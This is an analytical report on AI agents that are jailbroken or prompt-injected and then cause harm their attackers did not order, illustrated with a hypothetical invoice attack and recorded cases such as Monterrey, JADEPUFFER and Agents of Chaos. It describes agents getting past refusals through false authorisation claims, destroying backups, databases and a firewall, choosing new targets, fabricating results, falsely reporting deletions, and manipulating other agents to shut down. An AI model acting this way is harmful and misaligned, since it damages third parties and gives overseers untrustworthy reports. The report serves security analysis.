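# Jailbroken and prompt-injected AI agents that cause harm their attackers did not order

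## What counts as a subverted AI agent acting beyond its attacker's intent?

An AI agent is a language model that has a goal and a set of tools, and that chooses and carries out its own steps towards the goal. The tools are software functions, such as sending an email, opening a web page, running a command or paying a bill. Firms use agents to write code, answer customers and process paperwork. An attacker who gets past an agent's protections can make it steal data or destroy files. Sometimes the agent then does further damage that the attacker never asked for. This raises questions of cause and blame that ordinary computer crime rarely does, because an agent, unlike a stolen password, can pick targets and work out how to reach them.

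### How an agent works and what restrains it

In its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes how an agent works. A program sends the model a prompt containing the task and the available tools. If the model's reply names a tool, the program runs it with the inputs the model has filled in and puts the result into the next prompt. This repeats until the task is complete. Nobody has to write down the steps in advance. An agent told to "pay this month's invoices" works out that it must open the mailbox, read the attachments, check the amounts and log in to the bank. This makes agents useful, but it also means that an agent can choose a step nobody had in mind.

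A safeguard is anything meant to stop an agent from doing harm. The developer, the company that makes the model, trains it to refuse harmful requests. The deployer, which puts the agent to work, decides which files and tools it may use. Either may add filters, which are separate programs that scan the model's inputs and outputs. The user, who instructs the agent, may have to approve risky steps before the agent takes them.

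Refusal training only partly carries over to agents. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same model working as a chatbot, so safety also depends on the agent's prompts, tools and surroundings. Permissions also leave gaps. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes attackers who induce an agent to use its tools for an unauthorised purpose, even though each individual use is authorised. For example, an agent that is allowed to read the customer list and send email needs no extra permission to email that list.

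### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is input from an agent's own user that gets the agent to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a clerk might talk the firm's agent into copying out customer records to take to a rival. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material the agent will read, and the agent obeys them as if they came from its user. NIST makes the same distinction, identifying the attacker as the system's primary user in a jailbreak and as a third party in an indirect prompt injection, where the primary user is often the one harmed. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* likens prompt injection to social engineering, the kind of deception used in phishing emails.

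Prompt injection exploits a weakness more mechanical than gullibility. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose system asks a model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter meant the CV as data and the scoring request as an instruction, but the model receives both as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with nothing inside it that separates commands from data. Older injection attacks on databases can be reliably prevented because a database can keep the two apart. David C doubts that prompt injection ever will be, and calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, a deputy being a program that acts with its own privileges on someone else's behalf. An attacker who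 confuses an agent can do as much damage as the agent's tools allow.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections tend to break different safeguards. A jailbreaking user usually asks for something the agent should refuse from anyone, and the agent fails to refuse. A planted instruction may be innocent in itself. For example, a sales manager could properly ask the agent to email them the customer list. In that case, the agent fails by treating text in a document as the user's request. The attacks can also combine, since planted text may contain a jailbreak.

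The literature uses "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" inconsistently. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. NIST treats some attacks by the user as "direct" prompt injection, and *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* applies that term to attacks by users generally. Using one term for both hides who the attacker is, so this report uses "jailbreak" for an attack by the user and "prompt injection" for an attack by an outsider. A subverted agent is one whose safeguards have failed against either kind of attack.

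### The invoice

The rest of this discussion uses a hypothetical example. A firm has an accounts agent that reads suppliers' invoices, matches them to orders and prepares payments. It can open the shared drive, send email and delete files. An invoice arrives with hidden text telling the agent to send the firm's customer list to an outside address. When a clerk asks the agent to process the day's post, it reads the hidden text and starts to export the list, but the drive has too little free space. The agent deletes a large folder of backups, finishes the export and sends it. It also processes the invoice. NIST notes that a hijacked agent may do the attacker's task in addition to the user's, and in that case the clerk sees only a routine payment.

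The leak is *directed harm* because the attacker ordered it. The deletion is *excess harm*, meaning harm that a subverted agent causes without the attacker ordering it, even if the attacker would have welcomed it. The agent could instead have sent the list in parts, or stopped and reported that the drive was full.

The opening of the story is realistic. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) tested two current assistants, Claude and Codex, on an algebra quiz with a sixth problem that was in the PDF's text but invisible on the page. Both recognised that something about the document was odd but solved the extra problem anyway. The planted task was harmless, so the test shows that hidden text can add to an assistant's work, but not whether the same assistants would have leaked a customer list.

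Attackers are planting hostile instructions for AI systems on web pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes two searches of the public web, by Google and by the security company Forcepoint. Google searched an archive of two to three billion crawled pages a month. It found pranks and harmless advice to AI systems, but also instructions to hand over access keys or to try to delete every file on the user's machine. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. A planted instruction also shows only that someone attempted an attack, because an agent still has to read and obey it for the attack to work.

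These planted texts also differ in how much they leave the agent to decide. Forcepoint found one that gave any agent able to make payments step-by-step instructions for a complete PayPal transaction, leaving it little to decide. The line in the invoice specifies a result but not how to achieve it. When an attacker gives only a broad goal, the agent has *delegated discretion*, meaning that it chooses the targets and means itself. Most excess harm arises from these choices.

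### Ordered, foreseen, welcomed

"Beyond the attacker's intent" can mean that the attacker did not order the act, did not foresee it, or did not welcome it. In a simple theft, none of these is true. When an agent carries out the act, some can be true without the others, and the same deletion can produce four different combinations depending on who planted the text.

| What happens | Ordered? | Foreseen? | Welcomed? | Harm |
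|---|---|---|---|---|
| The list reaches the attacker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Directed |
| The attacker mistyped the address, and the list goes to a stranger | Yes | No | No | Directed |
| The agent deletes the backups; the attacker wanted a quiet theft and never thought about storage | No | No | No | Excess |
| The agent deletes the backups; the attacker has seen agents clear space before, dislikes the noise and takes the risk | No | Yes | No | Excess |
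| The agent deletes the backups; the attacker never thought of it, but plans to extort the firm and is delighted | No | No | Yes | Excess |
| The agent deletes the backups; the attacker counted on it | No | Yes | Yes | Excess |

The definitions of directed and excess harm use only the first test, whether the attacker ordered the harm, because an investigator can often recover an order from the hidden text or the log of a user's requests. It is harder to establish whether the attacker foresaw or welcomed the harm, since the investigator may never identify the attacker.

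The last row shows a drawback of this definition. An attacker might know that agents delete things when they run short of space, and for that reason not order the deletion. The harm would still count as excess, though the attacker would be hardly less to blame than one who gave the order. "Excess" means only that no instruction called for the act. How much the attacker is to blame is a separate question that depends heavily on what they foresaw.

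The ordering test is not always clear-cut. If the hidden text had read "do this firm as much damage as you can", deleting the backups would fall within the order even though it doesn't mention backups. If it had read "get the customer list by any means necessary", reasonable people could disagree about whether the deletion was ordered. A broader order covers more acts, which makes it harder to tell which of them the attacker had in mind.

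### Four kinds of excess

Excess harm takes several forms. The division into four that follows is a working distinction and comes from no published scheme.

In the most commonly imagined form, the agent chooses a harmful way to pursue a broad goal. The deletion in the invoice case is an example, since the attacker set the goal and the agent found a destructive way to reach it. Agents also do this without attackers. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents working over long stretches may derive intermediate goals that the people running them never specified. Freeing space on a drive is such a goal, and it was coherent for the agent in the example.

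An agent may also pick new targets. While looking for the customer list, the accounts agent might find a supplier's login details and search the supplier's records too, so that an attack on one firm also harms another. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes a similar case at a water utility serving Monterrey, Mexico. Claude singled out an industrial control gateway for an intruder who had not previously been trying to reach such systems, though the password attack on it failed.

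Some excess defeats the attacker's purpose. Suppose the loss of the backups sets off an alarm, and the firm's technicians disconnect the agent before it sends the list. The attacker gets nothing, and the firm has still lost its backups. The welcome test is clearest in this case, since no attacker wants to fail. An act that defeats the attacker can also be a means the agent chose under a broad goal, since that description concerns how the act came about rather than what it led to.

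Finally, activity may continue or spread after the attacker has stopped directing it. The accounts agent might save the hidden line in its memory as a standing rule and export the list again every month, long after the attacker has abandoned the address. It might also file the invoice where another department's agent reads it and obeys the hidden line. NIST describes planted text that instructs an email assistant to send copies of that text to everyone in the user's address book. Spreading counts as excess only if the attacker did not order it, so the NIST case is directed harm however far the text spreads.

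### Whose intent the existing terms measure

Most research terms for agents that stray are defined by the wishes of someone legitimate. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* uses "intent drift" for behaviour that departs from a profile drawn from trusted sources, such as the deployer's policies. The leak and the deletion both count as drift, so the term doesn't distinguish them. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) defines "unintended behavior" as unsafe, goal-directed action that departs from what the user wanted, and requires that nobody has manipulated the agent. The deletion closely fits this definition but fails the last condition, because someone used the invoice to manipulate the agent, even though the clerk's request was innocent.

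That definition does usefully distinguish goal-directed harm from a slip, in which the agent understands the task but makes a mistake carrying it out, such as clicking the wrong button. The deletion was goal-directed, because the agent removed the backups to free space it needed. *Overreach* is the general word for an agent going beyond its instructions or authority, with or without an attacker. Excess harm often results from overreach by a subverted agent, but a slip can also cause it. For example, an agent obeying an attacker might make a typing error and delete the wrong folder, causing damage that the attacker did not order.

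The broad categories of AI safety fit the invoice case no better. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing a system to cause harm against the developer's intent. It defines misalignment as the system knowingly causing harm that the developer did not intend, and a mistake as the system causing harm without realising it.

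The invoice case involves a malicious person, as misuse does, but that person is not the user and did not ask for the deletion. The agent took a destructive step on its own initiative, which suggests misalignment, yet it was obeying what it took for a legitimate order and may not have recognized the deletion as harmful. If it did not, the deletion looks like an accident, except that Shah and colleagues think of mistakes as cases without an adversary, and here an adversary's attack led to the deletion. They do say that their areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive" and expect many real cases to be mixtures. Their example is a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up the model, whereas in the invoice case the malicious person acts first.

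## What did jailbroken agents do unasked in recorded attacks?

The accounts agent and its invoice are invented, and records of real attacks are less complete. Investigators learned of most known cases because a criminal left the agent's transcripts on a server open to the internet, or because an AI company noticed the activity and closed the accounts. Most of these cases were jailbreaks, because the attacker was the agent's own user and got past its refusals by falsely claiming to have permission. Hardly any published case includes everything an investigator needs to show that a jailbroken agent caused excess harm: the attacker's order, some evidence of how the safeguards failed, and damage that came from a step outside the order.

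### What attackers leave to the agent

Attackers often give agents short, open orders. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company, which makes the Claude models, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some of it came from suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. Anthropic compares their method to "vibe hacking". The operator sets a general goal, such as retrieving data from a broad set of targets, and the agent examines the victim's systems, writes and runs its own scripts, and repeats this until it is done. The operator very often does not understand the systems the agent is working in. One suspected affiliate used a breach at a software provider to take data from about 200 of its customers, and agents did nearly all the work.

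This is an almost pure case of operators leaving decisions to agents, but it doesn't show that the agents did anything their operators would have considered unasked. Anthropic adds that people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them. Several of the most serious compromises came from operations where a person directed every step.

A novice's logs show such orders in more detail. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, OALABS researchers recovered more than 1,000 sessions in which one attacker used Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. The attacker had copied the agents onto someone else's server. The server's owner discovered the intrusion, downloaded the attacker's working directory and passed it on, including the prompts, the tools the agents used and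 the models' written reasoning.

Some prompts were as vague as "recon this", a request to survey a target. Claude looked for exposed services, identified likely weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, checked that it had access and collected data. For each target it breached, it also drafted a report estimating how many dollars the stolen data might bring in. The sessions document breaches of at least 14 companies but don't confirm that the attacker made any money.

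The attacker usually overcame the agents' trained reluctance to help with hacking by claiming to be doing security research or an authorised test. Across all the sessions, Claude raised nine policy blocks and Codex raised one. Most came when the attacker turned to making money from the data, which the agents often recognised that a genuine tester would not need to do. The attacker got round most of the blocks by rewording the request, and eventually obtained a list of options that included extortion and direct theft.

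Someone who has already used an agent to break into several companies probably wants more than a survey when they write "recon this", even though a break-in goes beyond the literal meaning of the order. Help Net Security does not match particular prompts to particular breaches. From what is public, the attacker seems to have directed the thefts and the agents seem to have chosen how to carry them out.

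The orders are clearer in a case that Reuters examined itself. *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX's Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (Satter, 2026) describes Aur0ra, a gang that deals in ransomware, which encrypts a victim's data so that criminals can charge for its recovery. Gambit Security, a Tel Aviv company, found a server that the gang had accidentally exposed. The server held 28 chat sessions with an agent in Cursor, a coding tool. The hackers told the agent that the work was part of a simulation. The agent carried out hundreds of malicious operations and refused only a handful of requests.

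One of the gang's orders was "Find any working passwords", and in another the gang asked for any administrator account. Such orders let the agent choose whose password to take, but they cover any password it chooses, so taking one is not excess harm.

Talos, Cisco's threat research group, saw similar orders in a large collection of prompt logs. The operator of a bulk email system sometimes wrote only "u do it". In another case, two long sessions contained more than 4,200 tool actions, while the operator mostly supplied goals, credentials and an occasional hint. Talos found no sophisticated methods of evasion. Often the user claimed to own the target, and the model complied.

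One agent described by Talos was inconsistent in what it refused, even with the same user. It declined to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, but in other conversations it attacked passwords after being told "it's my own site". It also widened its own task by moving on towards probing internal services after it took a test result as proof of a weakness in a website. Talos does not mention an order for that, or any damage from it.

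The email agent objected that the people on the mailing list had never signed up for the messages. When the attacker claimed that they were former customers, the agent withdrew the objection. It also made up an innocent explanation, which the attacker had not offered, for database names that suggested otherwise. The agent thus helped make the attacker's false claim convincing, which makes it harder to describe the jailbreak as something done entirely to the agent.

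Other attackers leave more of the work to people. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes workflows that relied on human approval and were used against an estimated 62 organisations. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* (November 2026) describes a ransomware attack in which a person did some parts at the keyboard and an agent ran others. If a person approves a harmful step before the agent takes it, it is hard to say that the step was not ordered.

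### Monterrey: a target the attacker had not sought

The attack on Monterrey's water utility in January 2026 comes closer to an agent acting on its own initiative. It was part of a campaign against Mexican government bodies, in which an unidentified intruder used Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to process stolen data. Claude stopped refusing early in the campaign. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes an account in which Claude first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied. HEAL Security's *Hackers Used Claude AI to Attack on Water and Drainage Utility Systems* attributes Claude's compliance to a claim of authorised penetration testing, in which an organisation commissions an attack on itself to find its weaknesses.

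According to Dragos, the intruder had no prior interest in industrial systems and knew little about them. The intruder asked Claude to gather intelligence across the utility's office network, where Claude came across a server that passes data between that network and the systems that monitor and control the utility's equipment. Claude identified the server's purpose, rated it a strategically significant target and found that a single password protected it. It then studied the manufacturer's documentation and compiled lists of likely passwords, some of them specific to the utility, for an automated attack.

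The published accounts do not establish whether the intruder approved that password attack, so it is unclear whether it was unordered. In its summary, Dragos says Claude executed the attack but does not mention approval. In the introduction to its full report, *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, the company emphasises "what the AI did without being asked". The unasked acts it lists are identifying the industrial network, judging it valuable and beginning to develop a way in, but not the password attack.

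Press accounts also differ. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that Claude recommended the attack and then directed two rounds of it. HEAL Security reports that Claude advised the intruder to carry out the attack, and reproduces a Dragos caption about a reply in which Claude identified the server as "the most promising next step".

The best clue is the caption, which suggests that Claude put the idea to the intruder in writing. That would have given the intruder a chance to accept or reject it. The intruder probably approved it in some form, though none of these accounts includes the answer. If so, the password attack was ordered, and Claude's own contribution was to find the target and propose it. The attack was unordered if Claude went ahead without waiting for an answer.

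Either way, every password failed, the intruder went back to stealing data elsewhere, and Dragos found no evidence that anyone had reached the industrial systems. The Monterrey case is good evidence that an agent can change what an attacker is trying to do, but much weaker evidence of excess harm, because the part Claude added did no known damage.

### Damage the attacker had little reason to want

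The clearest case of excess harm involves a firewall in Australia and looks like a mistake. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026) summarises Gambit's research on a suspected ransomware operator who used Claude Code against six organisations in late June 2026. At an energy utility, Claude tried to change the firewall's settings. Its commands failed, so it downloaded the device's configuration, edited the copy and uploaded it. The firewall then became unreachable. A summary by the website Rankiteo quotes the line "Yeah, I screwed up" from Claude's log and adds that outside scans confirmed the device was still offline.

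The operator's exact order is not public, but an extortionist inside a network has little reason to disable the firewall, especially if they may need it to get back in. Rankiteo also describes Claude creating a hidden remote-access account for the operator and reusing it across victims. An outage would cut off that kind of access.

Claude caused the outage by switching to a riskier method when the ordinary one failed, then making a mistake in carrying it out. The accounts agent that ran out of disk space also switched to a riskier method, but it didn't make a mistake in carrying it out. The attacker presumably wanted the settings changed and the firewall working, so the outage counts as excess harm under the ordering test even if nobody, including Claude, intended it.

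It is less clear how Claude's safeguards failed at the utility, but another intrusion by the same operator gives some idea. Claude correctly stopped when it recognised a live production system belonging to an organisation that had not confirmed its consent. The operator then opened a new session, claimed to have authorisation and repeated the request. Claude had no way of checking the claim, and it complied.

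A campaign against online shops is a second strong candidate for harm the attacker did not order. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes an operator who ran three AI harnesses, the programs that turn a model into an agent, against hundreds of retailers with almost no supervision. Between 10 and 15 September 2026, the operator launched 105 attack projects and compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees. The stolen data included more than 600,000 credit card records. In one case, the agent's cleanup routine destroyed the victim's data.

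That loss probably didn't benefit the operator, who was also planting card-stealing scripts on shops' websites and needed those shops to keep trading. But Sela found instructions in the operator's playbook that could lead an agent to delete data or clean up in ways that would disrupt a business. The harm was directed if the operator had instructed the agent, however carelessly, to delete the material that was lost, but excess if the instruction was to remove traces of the break-in and the agent also wiped the shop's records.

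This case also may not have involved a jailbreak. The harnesses were open source, and such programs can run models that rarely refuse requests. If such a model carried out the destructive cleanup, the case would show how an agent handles a loose instruction, but not how breaking a safeguard changes its behavior.

Talos describes a smaller example, in which an operator who wanted to take over a server had an agent repeatedly try an exploit against a public service. The takeover failed, but the service behaved as if it were crashing. If it did crash, its users lost a service that the operator had only wanted to break into. Intruders caused accidents like this long before they had agents, so a crash during an attempted break-in doesn't by itself show that an agent exceeded its orders.

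### JADEPUFFER: a ransom with no usable key?

The case that attracted the most attention is also one of the hardest to classify. In late June 2026, an AI agent attacked a company's database server. Sysdig, a cloud security company, named the agent's operator JADEPUFFER. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) presents the attack as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model drove from end to end. The agent broke into an internet-facing server, searched it for passwords and other secrets, and used it to attack a second server that held production databases.

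There it encrypted 1,342 configuration items, the settings a company's programs use to run and to find one another, then deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It then deleted whole databases. In a code comment, it called them "High-ROI databases to drop" and claimed that the data was already backed up to an outside address. Sysdig found no evidence of any backup.

According to Clark, the agent generated a random encryption key, printed it once and never stored or sent it, so the victim could not recover the data even by paying. The attacker would then have had no working key to sell, so the extra harm seems to have defeated the attacker's purpose.

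The code does not establish that the key was lost. An agent's model normally receives whatever its commands print, and JADEPUFFER's agent clearly used such output, since it diagnosed a failed login and issued a working fix 31 seconds later. The key may therefore have survived in the agent's transcript or in a log on the operator's own machine. Sysdig captured the commands but could not see the agent's prompt or configuration, so it had little basis for knowing what the operator kept.

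A decryption key would not restore the deleted databases, and if the comment about a backup was false, they are probably lost. But an operator could have ordered the agent to delete them, perhaps on condition that it copied them first. Deleting them without a copy would then violate the order, but only the prompt could show whether the order included that condition.

Clark could not tell whether the operator supplied the payment address or the agent made it up. The address appears as a sample throughout Bitcoin's developer documentation, which a model would have seen many times in training, so the agent might have reproduced it when it needed one. It also belongs to a live wallet that has 737 confirmed transactions and has received about 46 bitcoin. If the agent made the address up, any ransom would go to a stranger.

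Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes a less dramatic explanation from Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel. Walton thinks the operator was an amateur who had the model encrypt a system without making sure it kept the keys, and who never provided a payment address. This is plausible, and the lost key would still be excess harm, since failing to mention a key is different from ordering its loss. Walton's explanation does make the operator look careless, which matters to their liability.

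Sysdig gave more detail about the human role after its first report. Clark had earlier written that the source of the database password was unknown. In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark said that a person had set up and aimed the operation, provided its servers and chosen the victim. The password had not come from the victim's systems during the attack, which suggested that someone had obtained it in an earlier breach. *Industry Alarmed as First Agentic AI Ransomware Attack Is Discovered* (McCann, 2026) describes this as a clarification, issued after early coverage had called the attack fully autonomous.

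The server through which the agent entered may have been a decoy, left exposed by researchers to watch attackers. Clark does not say so, but does write that one stolen file was saved "inside the jail" and logged as a captured artefact, and that the agent acted on "planted" text it had read on a target. A decoy would also explain how Sysdig recorded more than 600 of the agent's commands.

The harm could still be real, because Clark describes the database server as a separate production machine. But the evidence of damage would then be mainly commands that passed through the decoy. The figure of 1,342 appears in a revised ransom note that the agent wrote.

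Nobody has established that the agent was jailbroken either. Sysdig has not identified the model, and CyberScoop reports evidence that the attack used several models. An operator can choose a model that does not refuse such work, and then there is no safeguard to defeat and the agent does not count as subverted. JADEPUFFER may be a case of excess harm, but it is not evidence of what jailbreaking does to an agent.

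### Going past the test, and making things up

One attacker in the Talos study, a Spanish speaker, built a permanent agent with the persona of a criminal hacker to look for weaknesses in small applications that run inside the messaging service Telegram. When the first model resisted, the attacker switched to an uncensored one that would not refuse. After guiding some of its work, the attacker let the agent go through a list of targets on its own and report what it found.

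Talos says that in at least one case the agent "moved well past demonstration". It copied a database of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records, played the app's in-game economy until it topped the leaderboard, and prepared a withdrawal. In its working diary, it also described renaming a victim's bot with a defacement label and watching how the victim's payment channel reacted.

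All of this would exceed an order only to test and report, but theft was evidently part of the attacker's plan. The attacker had also given the agent material on draining wallets, and investigators found a rebuilt copy of one victim's app that would let the attacker receive users' money. The defacement and the leaderboard fit that plan less well, since both could alert a victim the attacker was trying to rob. Talos mentions no order for either, so the agent may have added them unasked. Here too, the attacker got around the safeguard by replacing the model, so the agent that did the damage had not been jailbroken.

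The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 involved a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-backed group persuaded Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing and used it to carry out intrusions with minimal human oversight. The group aimed Claude at about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and chemical manufacturers.

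Claude also fabricated some of its results. The attacker had no reason to order this, and it mainly harmed the attacker, who could not rely on the agent's reports. The intrusions themselves were ordered. The fabrication matters more because investigators often reconstruct an attack from what the agent wrote about it, and that account may be false. JADEPUFFER's claim of a backup is one example of this problem. To address it, Sela separates three kinds of evidence: stolen data found on the operator's server, malicious scripts seen on live websites, and logs that include the AI's own claims.

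### Few clear cases, and interested witnesses

Only the Australian firewall case clearly qualifies as excess harm by a jailbroken agent, and even that classification depends on inferring what the operator wanted. The destroyed retail data would also qualify if the playbook did not order the deletion and the model was jailbroken. Most of the other conduct is better described as delegated discretion, because the agents chose passwords, databases and methods to serve goals the attackers had set.

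The small number of recorded cases is weak evidence of how often excess harm occurs. Victims usually see the damage but not the prompt, so they cannot tell whether the attacker ordered it or the agent did it unasked. Agents also exceed their instructions when nobody is attacking them, and there is no obvious reason they would be more careful when working for a criminal. But none of these sources compares the harmful episodes with the total number of jailbroken sessions, so we cannot estimate a rate from them.

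The available logs are also an unusual sample. Investigators obtained many of them because attackers failed to secure their own servers, and such attackers may be careless in their orders too. More disciplined attackers may give narrower instructions or leave no record. Anthropic says that it chose the most notable and novel cases to publish, and that they "aren't typical misuse".

Most of those reporting these attacks have something to sell or to protect. Dragos specialises in securing industrial networks and uses the Monterrey case to argue that utilities need to monitor theirs better. Sysdig sells tools for detecting attacks on cloud systems and recommends that kind of detection in its JADEPUFFER report. Both have an interest in making the agent's role sound striking, but that is no reason to dismiss their evidence. Dragos also weakens the more alarming interpretation by stating that it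 does not currently see autonomous AI attacks on industrial systems.

The developers have different interests. Anthropic usually describes people using Claude, even in operations where agents did most of the work, which keeps attention on the criminal. After Monterrey, OpenAI said in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* that the attack had used "non-OpenAI models", while its own GPT-4.1 had analysed and summarised the stolen material. Both descriptions may be accurate, but determining whether a person or the agent chose a particular step requires the prompts and the agent's actions in sequence.

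Reuters independently read portions of the chats in the Aur0ra case and identified six of the victims, which confirmed much of what Gambit had reported. But Satter writes that Reuters could not determine how far the agent's help had made the break-ins possible.

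## What do prompt-injected agents do beyond the planted instruction?

A criminal who jailbreaks an agent can read its replies, correct its mistakes and stop it. Someone who plants an instruction in a web page or an invoice usually writes it once, without knowing which agent will read it, what tools that agent has or whose permissions it holds. If the agent runs into a problem, it cannot ask the attacker what to do. Prompt injection should therefore create more opportunities than a jailbreak for harm the attacker did not order, but there is little evidence on whether it causes more of that harm.

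### One agent with two tasks

An attacker who cannot see the agent has to guess how much detail to give. A detailed instruction suits only the kind of system the attacker imagined. If the real system differs, the agent must improvise or give up. A broad instruction works on more systems but gives the agent more discretion. In the invoice example, the attacker could not have known that the drive was almost full.

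A prompt-injected agent still has its user's task and has to fit the planted instruction together with it, which attackers can exploit. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* describes a test in which planted text presented a harmful step as part of the security check the user had requested. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a Mozilla test in which a coding agent, while setting up a project for its user, hit an error that the attacker had arranged. The agent followed the project's instructions for fixing the error, which connected the user's machine to the attacker's server.

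In both tests, the agent did what the attacker wanted by persisting with its user's task. Similar persistence could lead an agent to cause damage that neither the attacker nor the user wanted, much as it led Claude to disable the Australian firewall.

There are also reasons to expect an injected agent to do less harm beyond the planted instruction. In the Mozilla test, the connection gave the attacker direct control of the machine, so the attacker could do the rest without the agent. And an agent that mistakes a planted line for its user's request may still refuse a clearly destructive step, because the injection doesn't necessarily weaken its training to refuse.

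### Agents of Chaos: what the researchers asked for

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had twenty researchers spend two weeks in February 2026 using six AI agents and trying to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to tools, lasting memory, scheduled tasks and messaging services. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine and could run any command, send email, chat on Discord and rewrite its own operating instructions.

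Each agent had an owner, who set it up and controlled it. Most of the attacks came from other people, whom the paper calls non-owners, usually just by talking to the agent. This raises the same problem as prompt injection, because the agent obeys an outsider as if that person had the owner's authority, although it is neither a jailbreak by the agent's own user nor an instruction hidden in a document.

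In one case, Natalie Shapira, who did not own the agent Ash, emailed it a made-up password and asked it to keep the secret. Ash said it would reply only by email, but it said this in a public Discord channel and revealed there that a secret existed. Shapira then asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting a single message, so it listed several options, including resetting the whole email account. It warned that a reset would delete every email and suggested that the cleanest solution was probably for Shapira to delete her own copy.

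Shapira asked for the reset. Ash kept looking for alternatives and then presented the reset again as a "nuclear" option. She approved it, Ash checked once more, and she approved it again. The reset wiped Ash's local email set-up, and Ash's owner had to reinstall it. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email in the online mailbox.

Shapira requested the reset after a clear warning and confirmed it twice, so the loss of the email set-up was directed harm, although Shapira and colleagues call the response disproportionate and write that the agent "chose an extreme measure". Ash proposed the target and a person accepted it, as apparently happened with Claude at Monterrey. But nobody asked Ash to reveal that there was a secret or to report falsely that it had deleted the secret. Both acts worked against Shapira, who wanted the secret hidden and then erased.

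The next day, Ash's owner asked it to summarise the previous day and post about it. Ash published a long account that again mentioned the secret. The owner's request conflicted with the outsider's, and by serving its owner, Ash undid part of what the outsider had asked for.

Other researchers tried to make the agents waste resources. One asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and then monitor that file, so that every check would change the file. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash listed wasted resources among the problems but left the programs running. The researcher, playing the attacker, had hoped for this kind of waste, but it is less clear whether they ordered it, because they never said when the monitoring should end.

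In a later attempt, a non-owner told Ash and another agent, Flux, to keep replying to each other's messages. They did, and without being asked, they also designed a protocol for coordinating agents. *Agents of Chaos* first reported that this exchange lasted at least nine days. In a later web edition, Shapira and colleagues put it at about an hour and say the agents stopped it themselves. The project's website also has a page of proposed corrections that came from checking the paper against the logs.

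The table separates what people or planted text asked for from what the agents added. It includes the "constitution" case, which the next part describes.

| Case | What the attacker asked for | What the agent added |
|---|---|---|
| Email reset | Deletion of one email, then a reset of the account | The idea of the reset, a public mention of the secret and a false report that it was gone |
| File monitoring | A timestamp in a file, and a watch on that file | Two background programs with no stopping condition |
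| Message relay | Replies between two agents | A coordination protocol, and a scheduled task that would check for messages indefinitely |
| False emergency | A warning about a named man, spread as widely as possible | Nothing clearly outside the order |
| Planted "constitution" | Attempts to shut down other agents, and removal of listed members | A link to the document, sent to another agent |

In the false emergency case, Shapira posed as Ash's owner and told it to warn as many people as possible. Ash sent the warning to its full mailing list and to others outside it, but the order covered almost any recipient.

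Shapira and colleagues showed that such failures can happen, but did not set out to estimate how often. They also ignored OpenClaw's security recommendations against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent's chat channels. The agents usually asked people for detailed instructions, even when told to act on their own.

### A planted document reaches a second agent

The constitution case is a true prompt injection. A non-owner, Negev, persuaded Ash to help write a set of rules for running the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and Negev could still edit it. Negev later added a list of supposedly banned members and "holidays" with special rules. The rules for one holiday required Ash to manipulate other agents into shutting down.

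Ash sent Flux manipulative emails and removed people, including Shapira, from the server. The planted text contained instructions for the manipulation, and Negev asked Ash to enforce the bans, so Ash was following instructions in both cases. Ash chose some of what to write in the emails, but doing so was part of carrying out the order.

When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash sent the link to an agent called Jarvis and explained what the document was for. Nothing in the document told Ash to share it, and no person had asked it to. This is the study's clearest example of an agent helping the attacker without being ordered to, although answering another agent's question takes only modest initiative. Shapira and colleagues say that sharing the link extended the attacker's control to a second agent, but they don't report that Jarvis acted on the document or that any damage followed.

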